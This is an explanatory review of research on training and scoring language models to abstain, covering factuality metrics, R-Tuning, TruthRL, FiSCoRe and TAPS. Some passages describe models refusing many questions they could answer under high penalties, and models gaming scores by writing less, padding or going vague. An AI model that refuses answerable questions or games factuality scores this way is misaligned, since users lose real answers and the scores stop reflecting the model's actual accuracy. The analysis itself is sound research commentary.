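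The same problem arises with real models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published factuality methods. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the original model attempted 188 and got 34 right. After training with FLAME, one of the five methods, it attempted 149 and got 32 right, so its risk (the share of attempted answers that were wrong) fell from 82% to 79%. Amatya and colleagues attribute this drop to the model declining more often, but declining at random would have left about 27 right answers and the same risk. The five extra right answers may mean the model got better at choosing which questions to answer, though so small a number could easily be luck.

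### Leaving things out of long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model can leave out any of them without writing "I don't know". FActScore, a 2023 method for grading biographies, splits a text into atomic facts, which are claims that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a source. The score is precision, the number of supported claims *S* divided by the number of all claims *T*, so a model can raise it by writing less.

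LongFact, a 2024 set of open-ended prompts, comes with a score called F1@K that measures recall as well as precision. Recall is the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the answer includes. Nobody can list all of those facts, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the score uses a target number, *K*. Recall is then *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *S* is the number of supported facts in the answer, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

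Take a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them true. Its precision is 60%. If the model writes only its four safest claims and all are true, precision rises to 100%. With a *K* of 20, however, F1@K falls from 0.60 to 0.33. With a *K* of 5, the short version wins by 0.89 to 0.75. The choice of *K* therefore does much the same job as the penalty for errors in short answers. Below the cap on recall, the formula even has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score:

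F1@K = 2*S*/(*T* + *K*)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true is above half the current score. Once an answer contains *K* true claims, recall can't rise further, and another claim helps only if its chance of being true exceeds the answer's precision.

Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids *K* and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, so readers can decide how to weigh them.

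Precision can be misleading when a model says very little, as with one that Amatya and colleagues trained using a method called FAITH. Their version of the method pulled the model toward one-word answers. When asked for biographies, it made an average of 0.6 checkable claims per reply, of which 0.4 had support. It had the highest precision of all the models they compared, 37% against 35% for the untrained model, but its recall was 2% against 47%. On a different set of prompts, its precision was 10% because they gave zero to any reply without a checkable claim. Leaving those replies out would have raised it to 78%.

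Measuring recall doesn't stop a model from being vague. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less useful but much more likely to be true. Each counts as one claim. If the model replaces the eight false claims in the 20-claim biography with vague true ones, precision and recall both reach 100%, even though it has learned nothing about the person.

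Padding can also raise a score, because a true but irrelevant claim counts as much as a relevant one. For every model that wrote at length, Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% to 46% of the biographies. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other prompts. These are upper limits, since people who checked a sample agreed with only 55% of the removals.

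Models also differ in how much they leave out. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), which compares answers with lists of reference facts, GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision on one set of prompts but limited recall. On SimpleQA, the same model declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got 90.5% wrong. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest a model can be cautious in long answers and still guess at almost every short question.

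### Would users accept more refusals?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objected in The Conversation in September 2025 that users won't accept frequent refusals. Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports that he also argued that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. If Xing is right, a score that favors model B may favor a product people stop using.

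The scoring formula can account for this objection. Giving 0 for a refusal assumes that it does the user no harm, but the user has lost time and still needs an answer. If each refusal instead carries a penalty of *r*, and the penalty for an error stays at 1, model A scores 10 − 10*r* and model B scores 20 − 60*r*. The scores are equal when *r* is 0.2, so A is the better model again if the harm from a refusal is more than a fifth of the value of a right answer.

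The usual reply is that the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the stakes. Wei and colleagues let users of the score choose a penalty for "their particular use case", while Kalai and colleagues want it stated in the instructions for each question. Someone settling an argument about a film may accept a guess with a 30% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43. With that penalty, model A scores well above model B. A nurse checking a dose may want 95% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 19. Both models then score far below zero, and the nurse would do better with a model that refused every question. If the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals were published, each person could calculate the scores with their own penalty, whatever penalty the leaderboard used.

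This reply addresses Xing's point about users better than his point about money. In low-stakes uses the penalty is small, so the model should refuse only questions it would very probably get wrong. But users notice every refusal and may never find out that a confident answer was false. A company that wants to keep its customers could therefore have reason to set a lower penalty than the stakes justify.

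## How is a model trained to abstain?

Penalizing wrong answers on a leaderboard changes how models rank, but models answer differently only if developers train them to. Developers can add examples of "I don't know" replies to the training data for the model to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and the ones that earn more reward become more likely.

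### Putting "I don't know" into the examples

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct answers to questions. Some of these answers are facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that such examples teach the model to guess, because they always give an answer rather than admit ignorance.

One method first has the model answer every training question once. Each training example then consists of the question, the correct answer, a line asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant sorts the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get "I am unsure".

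In this original form, R-Tuning trains a model to give the right answer even to questions it got wrong, and then to express doubt about that answer, so the model isn't trained to withhold anything. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later papers often mean that version when they refer to R-Tuning. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as assigning "I don't know" to questions the model can't answer. The difference matters when a trained model makes fewer errors, because examples that keep the right answer may have taught it new facts as well as caution.

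One answer per question is also a noisy test of knowledge. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model. In its main dataset, a question counts as known only if all ten answers are right. The model is then trained to repeat one of its own right answers to each known question and to decline all other questions with a fixed sentence. By contrast, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison method, also called R-Tuning, that samples 256 answers and counts a question as unknown only if all of them are wrong.

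| Method | Answers per question | Counts as unknown if | Reply to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, original | 1 | the answer is wrong | right answer, then "I am unsure" |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | any answer is wrong | a fixed refusal |
| R-Tuning, as used in TruthRL | 256 | all answers are wrong | "I don't know" |

If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will get ten attempts all right only 35% of the time, so Cheng and colleagues' rule will usually train it to refuse. If its chance is only 1%, it still has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, so the rule in TruthRL will usually train it to answer. The labelling rule therefore sets the probability of being correct above which a model is usually trained to answer. This threshold is close to 1 under Cheng and colleagues' rule and close to 0 under TruthRL's.

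Cheng and colleagues made this choice adjustable. They built a dataset for each of ten cut-offs, combined the datasets, and added to each question an instruction stating its cut-off. Users could then change the trained model's caution through the prompt.

They also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For a known question, the preferred reply was a right answer and the rejected one was a refusal. For an unknown question, the preferred reply was a refusal and the rejected one was a wrong answer the model had given. Plain fine-tuning only gives the model replies to imitate, whereas these pairs also discourage unnecessary refusals.

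All of these labels describe the model as it was before training, but every update changes it. If the model learns to recall a birthday halfway through training, the old label still trains it to refuse the question, and if it forgets one, the old label still trains it to answer. Such changes can be large. In An and Xu's experiment, described earlier, the model's accuracy on Pararel rose by more than ten percentage points during training.

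### Comparing replies within a group

Wei, Yang and colleagues avoid fixed labels by using reinforcement learning with the ternary reward. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the current model write several replies to the same question. Another language model grades them, and the algorithm then computes an advantage for each reply:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

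Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the model from drifting far from its starting point.

For a group of four replies with one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the ternary rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so the refusal's advantage is 0.25/0.83, or 0.30. A binary reward, which treats a refusal as an error, gives the refusal a different advantage.

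| Reply | Ternary reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 1.51 | +1 | 1.73 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

Under the binary reward, the model learns to avoid refusals just as strongly as wrong answers. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments, this soon reduced refusals almost to zero.

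The two rewards differ more when no reply is right. If a group has one refusal and three wrong answers, the ternary reward gives the refusal an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then reinforces the refusal as strongly as the binary reward reinforced the only right answer in the table. Under the binary reward, all four replies score −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

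A refusal can gain even when the group contains a right answer, as in the table. Suppose a group has *c* right replies and *w* wrong ones, and each wrong answer costs *L*. A refusal earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's mean reward is negative, which means *c* < *Lw*, or

*c*/(*c* + *w*) < *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. The left-hand side is the share of attempted answers that were right, which estimates the model's current chance of answering this question correctly. GRPO therefore reinforces a refusal when this estimate is below the threshold and discourages it when the estimate is above. With the penalty of 1 for wrong answers that Wei, Yang and colleagues use, a refusal is discouraged only if right answers outnumber wrong ones in its group, although they describe refusing as penalised in every group that contains both a refusal and a right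 answer.

The estimate is rough when the group of attempts is small. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and makes three attempts, wrong answers will still outnumber right ones about 35% of the time. But each estimate comes from the current model, so it doesn't become outdated the way labels do.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried combining the ternary reward with fixed labels. For questions labelled unknown, the reward was +1 for a refusal and −1 for anything else, including a correct answer the model had learned to give since the labelling. Accuracy minus error rate, averaged over four benchmarks, was 23.2 points with the labels and 25.6 without them. They attribute the lower score to the labels becoming outdated as the model learned. This is plausible, but the difference is small and they didn't test the explanation by updating the labels during training.

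Unlike training on written examples, reinforcement learning can reinforce only replies the model produces. If all the replies in a group are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, so a model that never refuses can't learn that refusing is rewarded. TruthRL therefore prompts the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. With this prompt and no additional training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined about 15% of the questions in CRAG, the benchmark that supplied the training questions. A group of only refusals also gives no signal, which is one reason a model can get stuck refusing during training.

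### Changing the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model, on difficult competition math problems, with a different penalty for each copy. Three of their results are below. The paper doesn't directly state the last two figures for right answers and refusals, so they were calculated by subtraction.

| Penalty | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Refused |
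|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and right answers by one point. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points and right answers by 25 points. Assuming that the two copies could otherwise solve the same problems, about 88% of the additional refusals from this second increase replaced right answers.

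When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, an answer with an 88% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.88 − 0.12 × 10, or −0.32, so refusing is the better choice. A large loss of right answers can therefore come from a high penalty for wrong answers as well as from poor self-knowledge.

Changing the reward for refusing has a similar effect. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues set *a* to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, giving thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and their model declined to answer 15%, 24% and 34% of the CRAG questions.

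### What the model can learn from the reward

The ternary reward scores replies without labeling which questions are unknown, so the model has to find a cue that predicts a wrong answer before it commits to one. The cue could be real internal uncertainty, such as probability spread thinly over many possible birthdays, or a surface feature of the question, such as its topic or the rarity of a name in it. If a model gets most questions about minor footballers wrong, refusing all of them will raise its reward, even though it knows some of the answers. When two cues predict failure equally well in training, the reward doesn't favor either.

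Training on written examples also leaves it unclear whether a model uses its own knowledge or recognizes patterns in the questions. Cheng and colleagues based each model's labels on its own answers to encourage it to use its knowledge. To test whether this mattered, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan.

| Source of the labels | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
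| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 35% | 17% |
| Mistral | 22% | 15% |
| Baichuan | 11% | 16% |

With borrowed labels, the model answered far fewer questions, but the risk of error in its answers hardly fell. It should have fallen further if the model had chosen the extra refusals well, which suggests that the model's own labels contained useful information about what it knew. However, the borrowed datasets also contained many refusals, which would lower coverage whatever their source, and Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the models at the same coverage.

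Data from the R-Tuning paper suggest that the labels also reflect how hard questions are for language models in general. Zhang, Diao and colleagues sorted the Pararel questions by whether LLaMA-7B answered them correctly, then gave the same questions to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions LLaMA-7B got wrong, with an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the answers are) of 0.69, compared with 0.48 on the others. The pattern held for most of their datasets and models. GPT-3.5 has no access to LLaMA-7B's knowledge, so something about the questions must make them hard for both. A model trained on such labels could learn to recognize hard questions without using its own knowledge.

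The same doubt applies to an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a model solves logic puzzles by working out which of five to seven people are telling the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model refused 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300 it refused only about 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the harder ones. The researchers conclude that the model learned when a puzzle was worth attempting. Its refusals clearly weren't random, but a puzzle's difficulty depends partly on how many people it involves, which is visible in the text. The model could have learned to refuse complicated puzzles without learning to detect when its own reasoning was failing.

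### Rewarding agreement among answers

One way to direct training toward a model's internal uncertainty is to measure it and include the measurement in the reward. An and Xu do this with FiSCoRe (fine-grained semantic confidence reward). The model writes ten replies to each question, each containing a short answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. A reply earns the confidence reward if it says "sure" and its answer is in a group of at least five, or if it says "unsure" and its group is smaller.

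Suppose the model answers a birthday question with 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. The method rewards "sure" on the five replies with 3 July and "unsure" on the other five. Older methods compute one uncertainty score for the whole question, so they would treat all ten replies alike.

An "unsure" counts as an abstention, but the reply still contains an answer. This makes generation three to four times slower than answering directly. It also lets an experimenter check whether that answer was wrong, which a plain "I don't know" doesn't allow.

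The confidence reward measures how well the model's answers agree with each other, and answers can agree but be wrong. If the true birthday is in autumn, all ten answers are wrong, but "3 July, sure" still earns the confidence reward and "3 July, unsure" doesn't. A separate reward for right answers doesn't correct this, because neither reply receives it. An and Xu also excluded questions on which the starting model's answers varied too little, so errors that the model repeats consistently were probably rarer in training than they would be in use.

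Agreement among its answers is also information the model already has. The confidence reward mainly trains the model to express in one reply how much its answers agree, which would otherwise take ten samples to measure. This is closer to acting on existing self-knowledge than to gaining more. The ternary reward compares answers with the truth, so it could in principle teach a model that it is unreliable on some kinds of question even when its answers agree.

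To evaluate the method, An and Xu count what the trained model does with the questions that the starting model got right (known) and wrong (unknown):

| Before training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Abstained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown | not counted | N₄ | N₅ |

From these counts they compute one score for answering and one for abstaining:

answering score = 2N₁/(2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

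abstaining score = 2N₅/(2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two. A model scores zero if it refuses every question or none. But it can still score fairly well by refusing at random. The earlier model, with 40 right and 60 wrong answers, scores 49 out of 100 if it randomly refuses half the questions.

An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on Pararel and tested it on Pararel, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SciQ (school science). The table gives reliability scores for FiSCoRe, the "I don't know" version of R-Tuning, and reinforcement learning with a single uncertainty score per question.

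| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| One uncertainty score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the kind of question it was trained on, and FiSCoRe did best on the other three sets. The two methods ranked in the same order with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The starting model was right on 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions, so it would have scored about 46 by refusing half of them at random, not much below R-Tuning's 49.5.

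With Llama, FiSCoRe's lead over the method with one uncertainty score came almost entirely from the answering score. On TriviaQA, its answering score was 82.6 against 70.5, while its abstaining score was 62.0 against 60.2. On Natural Questions, its abstaining score was slightly lower than the other method's. The reward for right answers, which has four times the weight of the confidence reward, may explain much of this. When An and Xu removed the reward for right answers in a test with Qwen, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could get the full confidence reward by giving a wrong answer that matched few others and marking it "unsure".

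## Do trained refusals fall on the questions the model would have got wrong?

Wei and colleagues believe that trained refusals do fall on the questions the model would have got wrong. They attribute the results of TruthRL, their ternary-reward method, to a "genuine recognition of the knowledge boundary" rather than general caution.

The study trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions from CRAG. It then tested the models on other CRAG questions, on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Each test had a version with retrieved documents and one without. The version without documents is the better test of self-knowledge, since a model with documents can refuse simply because it doesn't find the answer in them.

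The table gives averages over the four benchmarks without documents. "Prompt only" is the untrained model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The version of R-Tuning shown counts a question as unknown only if all 256 attempts fail. Coverage and risk are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
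| Llama | Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 62% |
| Llama | Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 75% |
| Llama | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| Llama | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 40% |
| Qwen | Prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 73% |
| Qwen | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 54% |
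| Qwen | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99.2% | 71% |
| Qwen | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 41% |

With Llama, TruthRL and R-Tuning answer nearly the same share of questions, so the accuracy of their answers can be compared fairly. About 60% of TruthRL's answers are right, against 37% of R-Tuning's. The prompted model was right in 38% of its answers, and dropping answers at random would have left that figure about the same. R-Tuning therefore removed many wrong answers without making the remaining ones more reliable.

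R-Tuning may still have refused selectively, because fine-tuning may have damaged its answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, Llama answered every question but got only 24.8% right. If R-Tuning did the same damage, its refusals removed 41.7 percentage points of wrong answers and only 4.9 points of right ones. About 89% of the refusals would then have replaced wrong answers, compared with 75% by chance. The same calculation for TruthRL, with the binary-reward model as the reference, gives 88% compared with 63%. R-Tuning probably did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning, because it doesn't train the model to give answers it could never produce itself, and Wei and colleagues suspect that such answers cause much of the harm. R-Tuning's refusals therefore probably replaced wrong answers more often than chance, but we can't tell from these averages how much more often.

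Averages over several benchmarks can also make a model look more selective than it is. MuSiQue is so hard that a model could lower its average risk just by refusing most of its questions and answering the rest as before. R-Tuning's Llama refused 70% of the MuSiQue questions but only about a third of those in CRAG and Natural Questions. The risk on each benchmark separately is more informative:

| Llama, without documents | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
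|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 53% | 53% | 61% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 60% | 62% | 54% | 85% |
| TruthRL | 30% | 41% | 36% | 66% |

TruthRL's risk is well below the prompted model's on all four benchmarks. R-Tuning's risk is lower than the prompted model's on HotpotQA, about the same on MuSiQue, and higher on the other two.

R-Tuning did better with Qwen. It got 54% of its answers wrong, compared with the 73% expected if the prompted model had withheld answers at random. But it answered only 21% of the questions. TruthRL answered one and a half times as many and got 41% of them wrong. Answering more questions normally raises the error rate, so TruthRL's lead over R-Tuning is clear despite the difference in coverage.

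### The evidence for a knowledge boundary

Wei and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from CRAG with documents. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with TruthRL refused 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong. The models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

TruthRL's model refused 84.5% of the questions that no method answered correctly, but only 24% of the full CRAG test. Part of that gap comes from how the subset was chosen, because leaving out the questions a model got right raises its refusal rate on the rest. The model refused 55% of all the CRAG questions it didn't answer correctly. The rise from 55% to 84.5% is still good evidence that its refusals concentrate on hard questions. But questions that no method answered correctly should be the easiest to refuse correctly, and the test doesn't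 measure how often the model refused a question it would have got right.

A second test uses comparison questions, such as which of two named candidates is larger. Wei and colleagues present the results as further evidence that TruthRL recognizes its limits. The prompted model got 49.5% right and 39.8% wrong, while TruthRL got 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong. Refusals rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the fall in wrong answers came from answering more questions correctly rather than from well-chosen refusals.

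The same is partly true of the main result. When Llama has documents, its wrong answers on CRAG fell over training from 43.5% to 19.4%, while right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and refusals from 7.7% to 24.0%. On balance, about a third of the fall in wrong answers corresponds to extra right answers and two thirds to extra refusals.

### Comparison at matched coverage

These totals don't show what happened to each question, but Zhang and colleagues compared every trained model with its own starting model, question by question. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. The models had to answer from memory, and the questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things. The researchers ran TruthRL separately for each of the nine pairs of model and question set, using that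 set's training questions.

They then compared TruthRL with outside selection from the starting model's answers at matched coverage, using three confidence estimators:

- Token probability is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of its final answer.
- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False".
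- Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the model tries again.

For semantic entropy, the model writes ten more answers, grouped by meaning as in FiSCoRe. If a share *p*₁ of the answers falls into the first group, *p*₂ into the second and so on, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers that all give 3 July have an entropy of 0. If the ten answers split five, three and two across three dates, the entropy is 1.03, so the method would withhold its answer to that question first.

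The table below shows distinguishing ability, the share of refusals that replaced wrong answers. The column for random refusals is the starting model's error rate, calculated from the published risks, coverages and abilities. The last column is TruthRL's answering ability, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Coverage | Random | Token probability | Semantic entropy | TruthRL | TruthRL's answering gain |
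|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 51% | 67% | 68% | 88% | 87% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 20% | 80% | 79% | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 73% | 40% | 44% | 87% | 86% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 50% | 63% | 65% | 86% | 85% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 20% | 78% | 76% | 90% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 78% | 33% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 3.3 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 77% | 49% | 59% | 77% | 78% | 6.6 |
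| Llama, PopQA | 43% | 65% | 70% | 86% | 87% | 9.1 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 90% | 19% | 34% | 72% | 71% | 2.8 |
| Average | 56% | 55% | 59.5% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 5.1 |

TruthRL's refusals replaced wrong answers 84.3% of the time, compared with about 55% if they had been random. The lowest percentage, 71% for Llama on TriviaQA, is the most impressive, because Llama originally got only 19% of those questions wrong, so random refusals would have replaced wrong answers only 19% of the time. Qwen2.5 reached 92% on PopQA, but random refusals would have reached 80%.

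Semantic entropy did just as well as TruthRL without any training, at 84.6%, and the two differ by less than 1.5 points in every row. P(True) averaged 74.8%. Token probability was close to chance, probably because these models reason in writing first and then copy the conclusion into a final answer, so the words of that answer are nearly certain even if the reasoning ended in a guess. If Zhang and colleagues had compared TruthRL only with token probability, it would have seemed to teach the models a great deal about their own limits.

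TruthRL still had the lower risk, averaging 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. The difference comes from its better answers. In all nine cases, TruthRL fixed more wrong answers than it introduced, with an average gain of 5.1 points. The prompts may explain a little of this gain, since they required the starting model to answer but allowed TruthRL's model to decline.

About one in six of TruthRL's refusals replaced a right answer. The same figures imply that Qwen3-8B refused about 39% of the PopQA questions it had originally answered correctly, but only 5% of those in TriviaQA. This fits the milder version of the rival explanation, in which a model picks out its mistakes better than chance but still gives up many right answers. But even a model with good self-knowledge could lose right answers this way. If it would be right on 30% of its attempts at a question, refusing is the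 best choice under TruthRL's reward, even though the refusal will sometimes replace a right answer. PopQA probably contains many such questions.

The results above come from models with seven or eight billion parameters and questions with very short answers. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.3-70B. Across their four benchmarks, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while its right answers stayed at about 51%, so the net increase in refusals came almost entirely from fewer wrong answers. This is encouraging, but some refusals may have replaced right answers while other answers changed from wrong to right, and there is no matched comparison with semantic entropy for this model.

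### Training for accuracy first

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, a model trained only to answer better should do equally well once a good estimator filters out its doubtful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their method TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). It uses the same starting models, questions and learning algorithm as TruthRL, but the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The trained model answers every question, and an outside estimator selects which answers to release.

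Their best estimator was a probe, a logistic regression that uses the model's internal state at the last word of its reply to predict whether the answer is right. They fitted it to the model's graded answers on the training questions. Unlike semantic entropy, the probe needs an answer key, but once fitted it takes almost no extra computation.

They also tested R-Tuning in its original form, counting "I am unsure" as a refusal, and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method that credits refusals differently. The table shows mean risk over the nine pairs. Coverage differs between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. The TruthRL row averages three versions that reward refusing differently.

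| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning did much better here than random withholding, which would have left a risk of about 55%. It did worse in Wei and colleagues' tests, but the labels, training questions and form of the refusals all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Using semantic entropy to withhold the untrained model's doubtful answers gave a still lower risk at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two abilities on R-Tuning's risk, so its higher risk could come from poor refusals, worse answers or both.

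The result against TruthRL is closer. TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of the 27 comparisons. It won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, by an average of about five points. On the other two models, it won only 8 of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher. The 27 comparisons are also not independent, because the same nine accuracy-trained models appear in each of the three sets. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, TAPS was only 0.2 points ahead of TruthRL.

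This is strong evidence that TAPS can roughly match abstention training, but weak evidence that it is better in general. Rough equality is enough for the question of self-knowledge, because it means that a model never rewarded for saying "I don't know" reached about the same risk at the same coverage.

Most of the improvement came from accuracy training, which raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every pair. Compared with withholding some of the starting model's answers, it lowered the risk in 81 of 90 cases, by 3.6 points on average. Llama's own confidence signals often became less informative during this training, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but a newly fitted probe remained almost as informative.

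Zhang and colleagues invented TAPS, so they have a stake in this comparison, as Wei and colleagues have in theirs. Both groups trained the rival models themselves, and both found that their own method did better. Zhang and colleagues' finding that TruthRL and semantic entropy did equally well is less exposed to this problem because they invented neither method, although it does support their argument for TAPS.

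### Better use of self-knowledge, or more of it?

Semantic entropy measures how much the starting model's answers vary when it tries the same question again. This variation picked out wrong answers as well as TruthRL did, so the starting model already had enough information to refuse equally well before it was rewarded for refusing.

The training's advantage is convenience, since TruthRL's model refuses in a single reply, whereas semantic entropy needs ten extra answers to every question and a comparison of their meanings. The simplest explanation is that training taught the model to act immediately on uncertainty that would otherwise show only across many attempts. If so, two of the four causes of falling errors apply here. The model acts on self-knowledge it already had, and it answers more questions correctly.

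An experiment that Wei and colleagues ran before developing TruthRL supports this. They had the untrained Llama answer each CRAG question several times and took its most common reply, which could be "I don't know". With more attempts, wrong answers fell while right answers and refusals both rose, so the untrained model could already refuse more sensibly when given enough attempts. After ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, the model hardly ever refused, however many attempts it had.

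Equal rates don't prove that the two methods refuse the same questions. Semantic entropy can't catch a wrong answer that the model repeats in all ten attempts, but the ternary reward penalizes it. TruthRL might catch some of these consistent errors, miss other errors that semantic entropy would catch, and end up with the same total. The most direct test would be to measure how much the two sets of refusals overlap, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

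In one related experiment on Qwen3-8B, they fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's model gave and used it to withhold some of those too. On TriviaQA, the results were almost the same as for TAPS. On Natural Questions and PopQA, TruthRL with the probe was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's coverage without the probe. The low-coverage results could mean that TruthRL's refusals carry some extra information, but better answers to the easiest questions would also explain them.

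### When training beat a threshold

A result from Mohamadi and colleagues seems to favor training over outside selection. They compared their models trained with different penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, with one trained by RLCR, which asks for an answer and a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the part of RLCR's reward that depends on *q* has an expected value of

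2*pq* − *q*²

which is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Mohamadi and colleagues then withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the answer threshold for the penalty, such as 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

Both methods started from Qwen3.5-4B and were tested on the same 2,538 competition math problems, 16 times each. The score below is the number of right answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong ones, per 100 problems. Coverage and risk are again calculated from the other figures.

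| Penalty | RLCR coverage | RLCR risk | Reinforced Hesitation coverage | Reinforced Hesitation risk | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 7.8% | 93.9% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 91.8% | 6.6% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 87.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
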